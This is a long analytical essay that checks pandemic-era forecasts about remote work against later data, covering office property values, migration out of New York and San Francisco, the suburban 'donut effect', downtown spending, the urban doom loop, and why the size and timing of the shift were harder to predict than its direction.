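The forecast's number has proved more accurate than its reasoning. Capital Economics had expected owners' income to drop by 20% by 2025, about twice the fall it later reported. It had also compared offices with shopping malls, whose values had not really recovered after customers moved online. By 2026 mall values were rising faster than those of any other property type and were near their previous high, though this was probably the high of 2022, not the one before online shopping hurt them. Office prices would have to rise by about 3% a year to regain their peak by 2040. They rose by 2% in 2025, and at that rate they would still be 13% below the peak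 in 2040.

Moody's used its forecast of 24% vacancy, which proved too high, to estimate how much value office buildings would lose. Bloomberg's *Empty Offices Risk Wiping Out $250 Billion in Commercial Property Value* (2024) reported that higher vacancy and lower rents would cost landlords $8 billion to $10 billion in revenue, which could reduce property values by about $250 billion, or 25 to 31 times the lost revenue. At a capitalization rate of 7%, losing that much revenue would reduce values by only $114 billion to $143 billion. Unless Moody's also expected buyers to require much higher yields, its $250 billion estimate would have been too high even if its vacancy forecast had been right.

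The forecast of a loss of "as much as $250 billion" gives a ceiling, so any smaller loss is consistent with it, but it looks wrong as an ordinary forecast. Gupta and colleagues value the country's investable offices at $1.78 trillion at the end of 2023. The 3.1% fall in appraisals in 2025 would be about $55 billion of that, and Green Street's index rose that year. Moody's also predicted in March 2024 that office values would fall by 26% by the end of 2025, according to CFO Dive. Prices were already more than 35% below their peak by May 2024, so the predicted fall was too small if Moody's was counting from the peak and far too large if it was counting from the day of the forecast.

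| Forecast | Direction | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Economics, June 2023: values down 35% by end of 2025 | Right | Right | Right |
| Capital Economics, December 2023: down more than 40% by end of 2025 | Right | Close | Right |
| Capital Economics: owners' income down 20% by 2025 | Right | Wrong | Right |
| Capital Economics: no recovery by 2040 | Unresolved | Unresolved | Unresolved |
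| Moody's, March 2024: a further 26% fall by end of 2025 | Close | Wrong | Wrong |
| Moody's, June 2024: up to $250 billion lost by 2026 | Close | Wrong, if not just a ceiling | Unresolved |

These grades use Green Street's index to measure prices. In January 2026, after that index had risen for a year, Capital Economics still expected office values to fall, so it may well have been referring to an appraisal index.

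### What could settle the forecast in 2029

The early drafts gave forecasts for 2029, and the published model's average path is nearly flat by then, so data for 2029 can test all the versions. The test is to compare the value of all New York office buildings in 2029 with their value in 2019, adjusted for inflation. An index of sales isn't enough by itself, because owners choose which buildings to sell and those may not be typical. By the cut-offs used here, the published estimate would count as right if the value fell by 42 to 51%, and the first draft's if it fell by 25 to 31%.

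We would also need the buildings' income to learn whether remote work was the cause. At the model's capitalization rates, a 46% loss of value implies that income has fallen by about 43% after inflation. Property tax records could supply this figure, because most cities assess a commercial building by dividing its income by a rate that officials set. As long as that rate stays the same, changes in assessments reflect changes in income, not in market interest rates. Nearly all leases signed before the pandemic will have expired by then. If prices are down by 46% but income by only 20%, the researchers will have predicted the loss correctly but been largely wrong about its cause. A 35% fall in value would be close to the forecasts in both the first and last drafts.

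## Did people leave the big cities?

Some people might leave the city if they no longer had to live near an office. In *NYC Is Dead Forever… Here's Why*, James Altucher, a former hedge fund manager who co-owned a Manhattan comedy club, predicted that New Yorkers would leave and not come back. He accepted that the city had recovered from the attacks of 2001 and the crash of 2008, but argued that faster internet made this time different. Average speeds had risen from 3 megabits per second in 2008 to more than 20, which was enough for reliable video meetings, so office workers could now live anywhere.

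He also expected the losses to cause further losses. Offices would stay empty because other offices were empty, home buyers would wait for prices to fall further, and restaurants would fail without other restaurants nearby. Some of his evidence was wrong. He wrote that prices for rentals and sales had dropped by 30 to 50%, but Newsday checked his source and found that the number of Manhattan sales had halved, while prices had fallen by 17.7%.

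James Altucher's essay appeared on 13 August 2020 and the comedian Jerry Seinfeld replied in the *New York Times* on 24 August, according to the entertainment site Cheat Sheet. Seinfeld expected New York to recover because "real, live, inspiring human energy" comes from people crowding together (CBS News, *Jerry Seinfeld-James Altucher feud raises the question*). He wrote that the city would "sure as hell be back" (Iervolino, 2020, *In op-ed, Jerry Seinfeld fires back at comedy club owner*). The economist Jeffrey Sachs agreed in *Jerry Seinfeld is right about New York's future* (2020), partly because the city's 111 billionaires depended on it for their fortunes. He thought the real challenge was getting them to pay enough tax to keep schools, hospitals and public transport running.

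None of the three gave a number, and Altucher's "forever" gave no date for checking his prediction. *Cities in a post-COVID world*, a 2021 paper by urban scholars, was more specific. It argued that people who went to the office only once or twice a week might tolerate longer commutes, so affluent professionals might move to suburbs and small towns near the most expensive cities. People had predicted the end of cities before. The technology writer George Gilder called them "leftover baggage from the industrial era" in 1995, but New York and San Francisco grew for the next two decades.

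### New York's losses and partial recovery

Between April 2020 and July 2022, New York City lost about 442,000 people, or 5% of its population. It had recovered half of that loss by July 2025. The NYC Department of City Planning's *New York City's Population Estimates and Trends* (2026) gives the Census Bureau's breakdown for each year ending in July.

| Year to July | Total change | Domestic moves | International moves | Births minus deaths |
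|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | −303,000 | −330,000 | +20,000 | +30,000 |
| 2022 | −85,000 | −213,000 | +84,000 | +34,000 |
| 2023 | +71,000 | −121,000 | +155,000 | +36,000 |
| 2024 | +163,000 | −94,000 | +220,000 | +37,000 |
| 2025 | −12,000 | −114,000 | +66,000 | +36,000 |

(The parts don't add up exactly, because the Bureau's method leaves a small residual.)

In every one of these years, more people left New York for the rest of the country than moved in from it. The recovery came from immigration. The city gained about 220,000 people between July 2022 and July 2025, but without immigration it would have continued to shrink, by about the same number.

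After 2022, the city's yearly losses to the rest of the country were close to their level before the pandemic. In the first two years, however, it lost about 320,000 more people this way than it would have at the later rate. No later year had an unusually small loss to offset this, so the gap in the population lasted, though people from abroad partly filled it.

Altucher was therefore right that the city's population would fall. It was 2.5% lower in July 2025 than in April 2020. He didn't say how large the decline would be, but 2.5% is a very small loss for a city he called "completely dead". His claim that the people who left were gone for good may be true of many of them, since net figures can't show whether the same people came back. Seinfeld was right that the city would recover, but there is no evidence in the table that the recovery came from Americans moving back.

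His reasoning fits Manhattan better. The borough lost 7% of its people in the year to July 2021, but over the next two years slightly more people moved in from the rest of the country than moved out. Cheaper rents may have attracted them, the opposite of the spiral Altucher expected. By July 2025 Manhattan's population was 1.7% below its 2020 level, while the Bronx's was 4.5% below.

The Census Bureau has also revised its estimates of New York's recovery. Its first estimate for the year to July 2023 showed the city still shrinking, but the next release showed a gain. In 2026 it raised its estimate of the July 2024 population from 8.478 million to 8.597 million, mainly because it had missed many immigrants. Anyone who checked Altucher's forecast in 2025 would have found a loss since 2020 of about 326,000 people, more than 50% larger than the revised figure of 207,000.

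### Other large cities

New York was an extreme case, and some large metropolitan areas grew quickly over the same period. The table gives changes between April 2020 and July 2025.

| Metropolitan area | Whole area | Central city | Net domestic moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | −2.7% | – | – |
| San Francisco | −2.6% | −6.0% | −327,000 (to July 2024) |
| New York | +0.1% | −2.5% | Nearly −1.3 million |
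| Washington | +3.0% | – | – |
| Seattle | +3.6% | +6.5% | – |
| Dallas | +11.0% | +1.9% | About +270,000 |

The Census Bureau's *Population Gains in Metro Areas Driven Largely by Growth in the Exurbs* (2026) gives the figures for New York, Seattle and Dallas, and its *Slow Growth Impacts Nation's Largest Counties Hardest* (2026) gives Washington's. The changes for the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas come from Fox News, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*.

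San Francisco came closest to the predicted exodus. It lost 59,000 people between 2020 and 2021 alone, according to USAFacts' *Is San Francisco County, CA's population growing or shrinking?* The Census Bureau's *San Francisco County, California* puts its population at 826,079 in July 2025. The city gained about 5,100 people in the year to that month, nearly all through immigration. Its net loss to the rest of the country was only 137 people, so the outflow had almost stopped, but the people who had left earlier hadn't come back.

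The wider San Francisco area depended on immigration too. Axios' *San Francisco is growing despite leading U.S. in population losses* (2025) reported that by July 2024 the area had gained 179,000 people from abroad and 48,000 from births minus deaths, which offset about two thirds of the loss from people moving elsewhere in the country. The area's population didn't grow in 2025, despite the AI boom and AI companies leasing a lot of office space in the city.

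Seattle is the clearest exception. It is another expensive city with many technology jobs, but its centre grew faster than many of its suburbs. Someone predicting population in 2020 from remote work alone would have expected Seattle's to change much as San Francisco's did.

When immigration falls, the resulting slowdown in population growth can be mistaken for more people moving away. Across the 50 American counties with at least a million people, growth fell from 1.1% in the year to July 2024 to 0.3% in the following year. In each year, these counties lost a net 6.27 people per thousand to the rest of the country, but net immigration fell from 13.44 per thousand to 6.27.

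Kolko's *With Less Immigration, Urban Growth Slowed in 2025* covers a longer period and finds that domestic departures from urban counties had been rising since the early 2010s, jumped during the pandemic, and were back on their earlier trend by 2024 and 2025. Kolko thinks the main cause is the cost of housing. The trend began years before the shift to remote work, so remote work isn't needed to explain it. Altucher had moved to South Florida, where Miami now loses people to the rest of the country at the highest rate of any large metropolitan area.

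*Urban Exodus? (2022)* found even less of an exodus in Britain. Facebook data on people's movements showed more people than usual leaving dense areas, but no exodus from large cities and no lasting change in where people move.

### Plans to move and actual moves

Upwork made the most precise prediction. In October 2020 it announced that 14 to 23 million Americans planned to move because of remote work, and that migration would soon be three to four times its normal rate. Bloomberg's *More Than 20 Million Americans to Relocate Amid Rise in Telework* (2020) reported that Ozimek, Upwork's chief economist, expected the moves within the next year, so the forecast had a deadline of about October 2021.

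The public radio station WFDD reported that 20,490 adults answered Upwork's survey in the first half of October. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Up to 23 million people in U.S. could move*, Ozimek was surprised by how many planned to move and commissioned two smaller surveys with new questions to check the result. The range of 14 to 23 million people comes from all three surveys.

The wording of the survey question may have inflated the total, though. The question, quoted in InsideHook's *Over 20 Million Americans Plan to Move Somewhere Else*, asked whether respondents or anyone in their household planned to move out of the area because they could work from home more. Upwork reported the answers as 6.9 to 11.5% of households, but 6.9% of the country's roughly 130 million households is only 9 million. To get 14 million, Upwork must have applied the percentage to roughly 203 million working-age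 adults. That could count people who had no plans to move, because if one person in a house of four adults planned to leave, all four could have said yes.

For *The New Geography of Remote Work*, Ozimek (2022) then surveyed more than 23,000 people to find out how many had moved. In October 2020, 1.8% of adults said they had already moved because of remote work, and 6.1% were planning to. By the 2022 survey, 2.4% had moved, a rise of 0.6 percentage points, equal to about a tenth of the planned moves. Given the sampling error in two surveys of this size, the true proportion could be anywhere from one in twenty to one in seven.

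Ozimek put the total number of people who had moved because of remote work since 2020 at 4.9 million, including those who had gone before the first survey. If we count all of them and take the low end of Upwork's range as the forecast, its skill compared with a baseline of no moves at all is

skill = 1 − (14 − 4.9)² ÷ (0 − 4.9)² = 1 − 82.8 ÷ 24.0 = −2.4

The prediction about the migration rate looks no more accurate. Even New York City's net loss of residents to the rest of the country reached only about three times its later level, and for just one year. For the national migration rate to reach three or four times its normal level, ordinary places would have had to lose or exchange residents about as fast as New York did that year.

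By 2022 the share planning to move had risen to 9.3%, and Ozimek argued that the effects were only beginning because people would wait to move until they trusted that remote jobs would last. He also argued that early data could mislead. Researchers at the California Policy Lab had found no pronounced exodus from the state in data for 2020, but eight months later they reported that its net losses to other states had more than doubled from their level before the pandemic. Ozimek was right to distrust early results. But if remote work had kept causing more moves, urban counties' net losses to the rest of the country should have stayed above their old trend, and Kolko's figures suggest they didn't.

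### The donut effect

Many people who left city centres didn't go far. In May 2021, Ramani and Bloom found in *The Donut Effect of Covid-19 on Cities* that people and businesses were moving from the centres of the largest cities to their suburbs.

They started with US Postal Service change-of-address forms, counted by month and postal district. Some forms cover a whole household, so they multiplied the number of those by an average household size and added the number of individual forms. They then subtracted departures from arrivals in each district and compared the result with the trend before the pandemic. They defined a city's centre as all the districts whose midpoints lay within two kilometres of the main business area. By this method, the centres of the 12 largest metropolitan areas had lost more than 15% of their residents, while the less dense half of the districts in those areas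 had gained about 2%.

Ramani and Bloom's December 2022 revision lowered the estimated loss to around 9%. They had assumed 2.5 people per household, the national average, but better data showed that households that move average 1.7 people. If every change-of-address form had covered a household, this change alone would have reduced a 15% loss to about 10%. Most of the apparent improvement may therefore come from this correction rather than from people returning.

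Even 9% may be too high. Ramani and Bloom compared the postal data with census figures for 2017 to 2019 and found that a net flow of ten people in the postal data corresponded to only about three in the census. Errors in the postal counts would produce a low ratio like this even if the counts were right on average, so we can't correct the 9% by multiplying it by 0.3. Still, the postal data show where people went more reliably than how many moved.

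Hybrid work explains the pattern well. Someone who travels half an hour each way, five days a week, commutes for five hours. With three office days, they could travel 50 minutes each way in the same total time. That is enough to reach a cheaper suburb but not another region, whereas a fully remote worker could live anywhere.

Ramani, Alcedo and Bloom (2024), in *How working from home reshapes cities*, later found that the effect had lasted. SIEPR's *For major US cities, the 'donut effect' persists* puts the loss from the 12 centres at 8% and reports that 58% of the households that left went to nearby suburbs. City Journal splits that 58% into 36% who went to the suburbs and 22% who moved to dense districts outside the centre of the same metropolitan area. The remaining 42% left the metropolitan area, mostly for smaller cities, and very few chose the countryside.

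The first version of the study had found little movement between cities, but its conclusion changed as more data came in. Ozimek had responded to the early finding with the caveat that "the donut can be huge", because house prices were rising quickly in places more than two hours from New York. The census figures partly support him. The New York metropolitan area had a net loss of nearly 1.3 million people to the rest of the country. The city accounts for about 911,000 of that, so the rest of the area lost almost 400,000. Many suburban residents were leaving while people from the centre were moving in.

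The 8% estimate for the centres comes from change-of-address forms, which miss people who arrive from abroad. This helps explain why it is so much larger than the 1.7% fall in Manhattan's total population. Through domestic moves alone, Manhattan had a net loss of about 125,000 people between April 2020 and July 2025, or 7.4% of its 2020 population, which is close to the postal estimate. The donut effect and the recovery are both real, but the recovery appears only in counts that include immigrants.

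The effect is also mostly limited to the biggest cities. Ramani and Bloom found a smaller donut effect in the next 38 metropolitan areas and almost none in the rest, where fewer people have jobs they can do at home. The urban scholars who expected professionals to move to the outskirts in 2021 were right about the direction, and the mechanism they described later fitted the data.

### Spending in city centres

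People who work from home tend to buy lunch near home instead of near the office. In 2021 Barrero, Bloom and Davis forecast that remote work would lower spending in major city centres by at least 5 to 10% compared with before the pandemic. They gave no date and named no city, and because they said "at least", any larger fall would also fit the forecast.

Fortune (2022) reported a British study in which areas with 20% less commuting had lost an average of 7% of local spending. This is the closest match and falls within the forecast range, but the figure is for neighbourhoods in another country.

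Card data show a shift in the same direction across many more cities. Ramani and colleagues used Mastercard records for 118 cities around the world, and City Journal reported that spending in the suburbs had risen by 10 to 15 percentage points relative to the centres. Because this figure is relative, spending in the centres need not have fallen. The gap would be 13 points if suburban spending rose by 8% and spending in the centre fell by 5%, or if they rose by 15% and 2% respectively.

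The ifo Institute's *Pandemic and Remote Working Push Consumption out of German City Centers* (2022), also based on Mastercard data, found that purchases had moved to residential areas and suburbs, mainly in Berlin, Munich and Hamburg, and more on weekdays than at weekends. The drop in commuting is the likelier explanation for this shift, because fear of infection or a taste for online shopping should have affected weekends as much as weekdays.

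The available figures for American cities are in dollars. According to Smart Cities Dive, workers in New York, Los Angeles and Washington were each spending over $4,000 a year less near their workplaces in early 2023, and New York was losing more than $12 billion a year in total. A $12 billion loss would be 10% of pre-pandemic spending in the city's centre if that spending had been $120 billion, and 5% if it had been $240 billion. The forecast was right that spending would fall, and the size of the fall it predicted is plausible but can't be checked without the pre-pandemic figure. The estimate of the loss also comes from the same research project as the forecast and relies on what workers say they spend.

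### The urban doom loop

Altucher's "death spiral" resembles what others later called the urban doom loop. Remote work lowers the value of offices and brings in fewer commuters, so the city collects less property tax and sales tax. Because American cities generally have to balance their budgets, the city must raise taxes or cut services such as policing and transport. Residents and companies respond by leaving, which lowers property values and tax revenue again.

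The argument depends on how much each round of losses adds to the next. If the first round costs a city a share *L* of its revenue, and every dollar lost leads to a further loss of *r* dollars, then

total loss = *L* ÷ (1 − *r*)

Suppose a city first loses 5% of its revenue. If *r* is 0.3, the total loss is about 7%. If *r* is 0.8, it is 25%. The decline continues without limit only if *r* is 1 or more, so a city can go through every step of the loop and still stabilize.

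New York and San Francisco were both heavily exposed. Office values fell sharply in both, so the first link held. Bloom thinks the second link held too, and told SIEPR that in major cities "tax revenues have gone down, and spending has gone up". Ramani and colleagues also found that home values in the centres had fallen 40 percentage points behind those in the suburbs, which matters for cities that rely on property tax.

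Lost sales tax is probably a small part of the loop in New York. The city's own sales tax is 4.5%, so losing $12 billion in taxable spending would cost it about $540 million a year, or 6% of the $9 billion deficit Altucher cited in 2020. The actual loss must be lower, because many Manhattan commuters live in Brooklyn or Queens and now spend some of that money there, where the city still taxes it.

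The population figures give little support to the last link in the loop, in which worse services drive residents away. If that link were strong, the cities' losses of residents to the rest of the country should have grown after 2022 as budget problems built up. Instead, they fell back to about their old level in New York and almost disappeared in San Francisco. Companies have also been taking more office space in both cities. Federal aid probably helped to break the loop early, since Congress gave state and local governments $350 billion in 2021.

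When new estimates showed San Francisco's population rising in December 2023, H.D. Palmer, a spokesperson for California's finance department, called them a "crushing blow" to people who saw a doom loop there, according to Fortune (2023). But a city can gain residents and still lose revenue, particularly if a large share of its taxes used to come from a few downtown towers.

Property tax also responds slowly. California taxes a building on its purchase price, raised by no more than 2% a year, until someone buys it or the owner wins a reduction. A tower last sold decades ago may still have a taxable value below its market price, even if that price has fallen sharply. But a tower that sold near the peak can lose much of its taxable value at the next sale. San Francisco could therefore keep losing office tax revenue for years after its residents stopped leaving.

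## Why was direction easier to predict than size and timing?

Most of the forecasters discussed so far were right that people would work at home more than in 2019, that offices would be emptier and that the buildings would be worth less. They were much less accurate about the size and timing of these changes. Part of the reason is that Americans did only about 7% of their workdays at home in 2019, so the share had much more room to rise than to fall.

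A forecaster predicting how much office space companies will give up has to multiply several fractions, such as the share of jobs that people can do at home, the share of people in those jobs who do work at home, and the share of their desks that employers then stop renting. None of the fractions can be negative, so a mistake in one of them can't turn a fall in demand into a rise. But the mistakes compound, so someone who overestimates three of the fractions by 25% each will predict nearly twice the true effect (1.25³ = 1.95), and someone who underestimates each by 25% will predict less than half of it (0.75³ = 0.42).

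### From possible to actual

The best-known feasibility estimate appeared on 27 March 2020, while offices were still closing. In *How Many Jobs Can Be Done at Home in the United States?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) used O*NET, a US government database that describes what each occupation involves. They ruled out occupations with features that clearly prevent working entirely from home, such as daily work outdoors or a heavy reliance on vehicles and machinery, and counted the workers in all the others. By this count, 37% of American jobs could be done entirely from home, and those jobs paid 46% of all wages. The first version gave 34% of jobs because of a coding error, which they corrected ten days later.

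We can't compare the 37% directly with a share of workdays, because it counts jobs. To convert one into the other, we need two more numbers:

share of workdays at home = share of jobs × share of those workers who use the option × share of their week at home

If everyone in the 37% of jobs that can be done from home worked there all week, 37% of workdays would be spent at home. If half of them did so two days in five, the share would be 37% × 50% × 40% = 7.4%, about the 2019 level. The feasibility estimate is the same in both cases.

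The estimate isn't a strict ceiling either, because it leaves out jobs people can do partly at home. Barrero and colleagues give the example of college professors, who have to teach in a classroom but can grade assignments anywhere. They think the amount of home working is a matter of choice in at least half of American jobs. If all of today's home working came from Dingel and Neiman's 37% of jobs, people in those jobs would have to work from home 3.5 days a week on average to produce a national share of 26%. Some home working probably comes from jobs the estimate excluded.

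Employers also make different choices about the same job. Barrero and colleagues cite an analysis of 2022 job advertisements for engineers at four carmakers. None of Tesla's ads allowed any remote work, compared with 8% of Ford's, 23% of General Motors' and 45% of Honda's. In 2019 the share was close to zero at all four. Engineers' tasks can't differ enough between Tesla and Honda to explain that gap, so even a forecaster who knew exactly which tasks engineers could do at home would have had to guess what their managers would allow.

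Even the share of workers who can work from home depends on how "can" is defined. The Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, reported that in October 2025 about 36% of American workers were remote at least some of the time, and that the share was 45% among those whose roles can accommodate it. If both figures are right, about 80% of workers have such roles, more than twice Dingel and Neiman's share. This may be because Barrero and colleagues, who run the survey behind these figures, count people as able to work from home if they have done so at any time since 2020.

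### Waiting for leases to end

A company that needs less office space usually has to keep paying for the excess until its lease ends. Suppose all tenants have ten-year leases, a tenth of the leases expire each year, and every tenant takes 20% less space on renewal. Total leased space then falls each year by 10% × 20% = 2% of its original level, so it is down 10% after five years and 20% after ten.

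Someone who checked after a year might conclude that remote work had hardly affected offices. A 2020 forecast that companies would rent 20% less space by 2025 would have been right about what each tenant would do, but the predicted fall would have been twice the actual one.

Early results are also hard to extrapolate because the first tenants to renew may not be typical. The last column of this table shows what happens if tenants who renew in the first five years cut their space by 30% and the others by 10%.

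| Years since the change | Leases renewed | Fall in space, all tenants cut 20% | Fall in space, early tenants cut more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 3% |
| 5 | 50% | 10% | 15% |
| 10 | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Both columns end at 20%, but a forecaster who saw a 15% fall after five years and assumed it would continue at the same rate would predict 30%. The forecasts of office values had this problem. The rough estimate by Gupta and colleagues of a 34% fall in rents assumed that the remaining tenants would cut back as much as the first ones. If they cut back only half as much, the fall would be about 25%.

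Tenants can reduce their office space sooner by subletting it, or delay the change by renewing their leases for a year or two while they decide. Home working spread within weeks, but leases take about a decade to catch up, so even when a forecast is right about home working, its prediction for office space can look wrong for years.

### How many desks a three-day week needs

A company also can't cut its space in proportion to the time people spend at home. Take 100 people who each come in three days a week. If they spread themselves evenly, 60 are in on any day and the company needs 60 desks. If they all choose Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday, it needs 100 desks and saves nothing, although the office is empty for two days a week. The number of desks depends on the busiest day:

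desks needed = staff × share present on the busiest day

Actual attendance falls between these extremes. Williams (2022), in *Return-to-office occupancy rates are bound to hit a ceiling*, reported Kastle's swipe-card figures for the week of 5 December 2022. Occupancy averaged 49% of its pre-pandemic level, but was almost 57% on Tuesday, 56% on Wednesday and 51% on Thursday, so Monday and Friday must have averaged only about 40%. A company with the same pattern would give up 51% of its desks if it planned for its average day, but 43% if it planned for Tuesdays.

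The true difference is probably larger, because Kastle's figures combine many companies. If one firm fills its office on Tuesday and leaves it empty on Thursday, and another firm of the same size does the opposite, their combined occupancy is 50% on both days, even though each needs a desk for every employee.

Companies could spread people out more across the week, but this would defeat much of the purpose of coming in. *The Big Shift in Working Arrangements* (Davis, 2025) describes a team of five who each work at home on a different day of the week. They do only 20% of their work at home, but they can never all meet in person. If each person instead came in on three days chosen at random, all five would be in on only about 8% of days (0.6⁵), or roughly once every two and a half weeks.

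Forecasters could have predicted some of this. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Home-based workers*, using figures collected before the pandemic, shows that 38% of people who worked at home did so on Mondays and the same share on Fridays, compared with 29% on Thursdays. But that gap is modest, and forecasters couldn't have predicted from it how crowded Tuesdays would become.

Mark Ein, Kastle's chairman, expected occupancy to level off at around 60%. As Bloom (2025) noted in *Where are we on Working from Home?*, it did level off, but this began in 2023, when occupancy was about 50% or less. By the cut-offs used here, Ein's figure was close for that year.

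### Interest rates and new tenants

All these steps concern remote work, but other events affected the same outcomes. Suppose remote work reduces an office building's income by 10%, and a forecaster predicts this perfectly. If the capitalization rate also rises from 5% to 7%, the price falls by 36% (0.9 × 5 ÷ 7 = 0.64). If the rate instead drops to 4.5%, the price doesn't change. Forecasting office values therefore also required a good forecast of interest rates, and few people in 2020 expected them to rise as much as they did.

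New tenants can have a similar effect on demand. If companies in a city give up 2 million square feet a year because of remote work while a growing industry takes 3 million, occupied space rises by 1 million a year. AI companies have recently been that growing industry in San Francisco, so a forecast there could be right about remote work and still get the direction of demand wrong.

Direction was easy to predict mainly for remote work itself, which the pandemic affected directly and strongly. It was harder to predict for building prices and city populations, which interest rates or immigration could affect as much as remote work could.

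### Fifty years of early forecasts

People had been predicting the end of the commute for decades. In September 1964 the science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke told BBC viewers that "men will no longer commute. They will communicate" (Thier, 2024, *A British sci-fi writer correctly predicted almost everything about modern living*). Clarke was imagining the city of the year 2000, but he also said it might take 50 years before someone could do business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London.

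The second date was about right, because by 2014 a person with a laptop and a good connection could do much office work from Bali. But the forecast was about what would be possible, not how many people would do it. Government Executive's *The Invention of Telecommuting* (2015) reported that only 4.5% of Americans worked mostly at home, up from 3.2% in 2000.

Jack Nilles, a former NASA engineer who coined the word "telecommuting", went further than Clarke and ran a trial. In 1973 he and his colleagues had an insurance company's staff work at sites in the Los Angeles suburbs, nearer to their homes. Nilles later said that staff turnover had fallen from a third to zero and productivity had risen by 15%, according to Computing's *Fifty years of telecommuting*, though he was assessing his own project. The company still dropped the scheme. Nilles blames its "radical nature" in *The Original Report*,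 and told Computing that managers also feared unions would organize the suburban workplaces. Thirty years later the company was offering telecommuting.

In 1980 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted in *The Third Wave* that people would work in an "electronic cottage", linked to the office by cheap computers. Four years later, Time's *Telecommuting from a Flexiplace* described that vision as under "heated revision". But in 1988 Toffler told the Los Angeles Times, in *New Technology Opens Door for More Workers to Stay at Home*, that critics had called the idea Utopian but that far more people were now working at home than anyone had imagined. By 1993 the management writer Peter Drucker was calling the commute to the office obsolete, in a passage quoted in *Toffler's tomorrow, Today* (2022).

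The table shows how many people usually worked at home around those dates, calculated from counts in Kuenzi and Reschovsky (2001), *Home-Based Workers in the United States*.

| Forecaster | Year | Workers usually at home |
|---|---|---|
| Arthur C. Clarke | 1964 | 7.2% in 1960, 3.5% in 1970 |
| Jack Nilles | 1973 | 3.5% in 1970, 2.3% in 1980 |
| Alvin Toffler | 1980 | 2.3% in 1980 |
| Peter Drucker | 1993 | 3.0% in 1993 |

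(The 1993 figure comes from a housing survey and the others from the census. Both asked how people usually got to work, so they miss anyone who worked at home one or two days a week.)

By this measure, even the direction Clarke predicted looked wrong for 16 years. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Increase in At-Home Workers Reverses Earlier Trend* (1998) attributes the drop to family farmers giving up farming and to doctors and lawyers leaving their home offices for group practices. But Clarke was talking about office work, which the census didn't separate out. In time diaries, which count full days of paid work at home, the share was under 0.5% in 1965 and rose slowly from there.

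The number of home workers rose by 56% between 1980 and 1990. In 1998 the Census Bureau expected "even more significant increases" in their share of the workforce by 2000, because of personal computers and the internet. But HispanicAd's *Census* (2004) reported that the number rose by only 23% in the 1990s. Their share of the workforce rose by about 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points that decade, compared with about 0.7 in the 1980s. The Bureau predicted the direction correctly but overestimated the size of the increase, even though it was forecasting only two years ahead.

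Drucker and Nilles both considered the technology, but with hindsight it wasn't good enough for most office work. Drucker listed tools that he thought were already good enough, including electronic mail, two-way video and the modem, and Nilles had written that the basic technologies were largely available. But Barrero and colleagues point out that video platforms such as Zoom and Teams and file-sharing services such as Dropbox didn't exist even in 2000. The share of American adults with broadband at home rose from zero in 2000 to more than 70% in 2018, but people still worked at home on only 7% of days in 2019.

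A careful forecaster in 2019 could have ignored the futurists and extended the trend, but the result would have depended heavily on whether they assumed linear or exponential growth. Remote work's share rose from 0.5% in 1965 to 7% in 2019. If it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it would take almost 160 more years to reach today's 26%. If it kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would take about 27 years. Barrero and colleagues' figure of almost 40 years falls between the two.

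### The forced experiment

Barrero and colleagues argue that people didn't start working from home sooner, even though it suited so many of them, because neither workers nor employers knew how well it would go until the pandemic made them all try it at once. In the current version of their working paper, they estimate that this forced experiment accounts for over 90% of the rise in home working since 2019.

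Davis, one of the three economists, explains the logic with a toy model. Before the pandemic, everyone believes people are 10% less productive at home. Workers like being at home enough to accept a 5% pay cut for it, but that doesn't cover the expected loss, so nobody works from home. Then the pandemic sends everyone home. Half find it as unproductive as they expected, and the other half find it goes better.

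| How much better than expected, for half of workers | Their new estimate of productivity at home | Who stays at home | Change in overall productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 6% lower than in the office | Nobody | None |
| 8 points | 2% lower | Half of workers | −1% |
| 12 points | 2% higher | Half of workers | +1% |

The model also shows why size was hard to predict. Between the first row and the second, the surprise grows by only four points, but the share of people at home jumps from zero to half. Real people have different preferences and jobs, so the change would be smoother, but a small error in estimating the surprise could still produce a large error in predicting the outcome.

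The direction was much safer to predict because almost nobody worked from home at the start, so trying it could hardly lead to less of it. Suppose half of workers found home working 8 points better than they expected and the other half found it 8 points worse. The average surprise is zero, but the first half stay at home and the second half go back to the office, where they would have been anyway, so home working still rises.

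Before 2020 few firms were willing to try large-scale remote work. James Gorman, then head of the bank Morgan Stanley, said in 2020 that three months earlier he would have called sending 90% of his staff home "a test I'm not prepared to take", because the consequences of being wrong would have been so serious. A firm that tried it alone would also have learned less than it could when other organizations were remote too. Davis gives the example of a law firm, which could have sent its own lawyers home in 2019 but couldn't have found out what happens when the courts, its clients and rival firms do the same.

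There is good evidence that the experiment mattered. In surveys from July 2020 to March 2021, most Americans who worked from home said they were at least as productive as they had expected, and employers tended to plan more home working for people whose productivity had exceeded their expectations by more. Davis shows the same link in all 27 countries of an international survey. Barrero and colleagues also report more home working in places with longer and stricter lockdowns, which is useful because it doesn't depend on people remembering what they had expected.

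The 90% figure is less certain. It comes from a model the economists fitted to their own survey, and nobody can observe what would have happened without a pandemic. After months at home, respondents had to recall what they had expected in 2019, and those who enjoyed working from home may have exaggerated how well it went. The 2021 version of the paper also gave more weight to other causes. In it, Barrero and colleagues listed five reasons for the rise, including new equipment and skills, less stigma and a lingering fear of infection. If experimentation explains over 90% of the rise, the other causes can explain little of it, unless the model treats some of them as results of the experiment.

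This explanation doesn't fit Nilles's insurance company well. The company ran the experiment, got results that Nilles considered excellent, and stopped. Information alone wasn't enough to persuade it, and perhaps it would have needed to see other companies doing the same.

The shift needed both the pandemic and the technology, so dividing the credit between them is also misleading. Davis thinks the same virus twenty years earlier wouldn't have produced a comparable shift. Without broadband, people would mostly have learned that working at home went badly. But he also thinks that without the pandemic, the shift would have taken many more years, even with all the tools in place.

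A technology can therefore be ready, or nearly ready, for a long time while few people use it, and then most of the change can come within a few weeks. Between 1965 and 2019, a forecast that the share of remote work would stay the same as the year before would have been nearly right every year, but it would have failed completely in the spring of 2020. Someone who predicted a sudden shift every year after Clarke's broadcast would have been wrong 55 times before being right.

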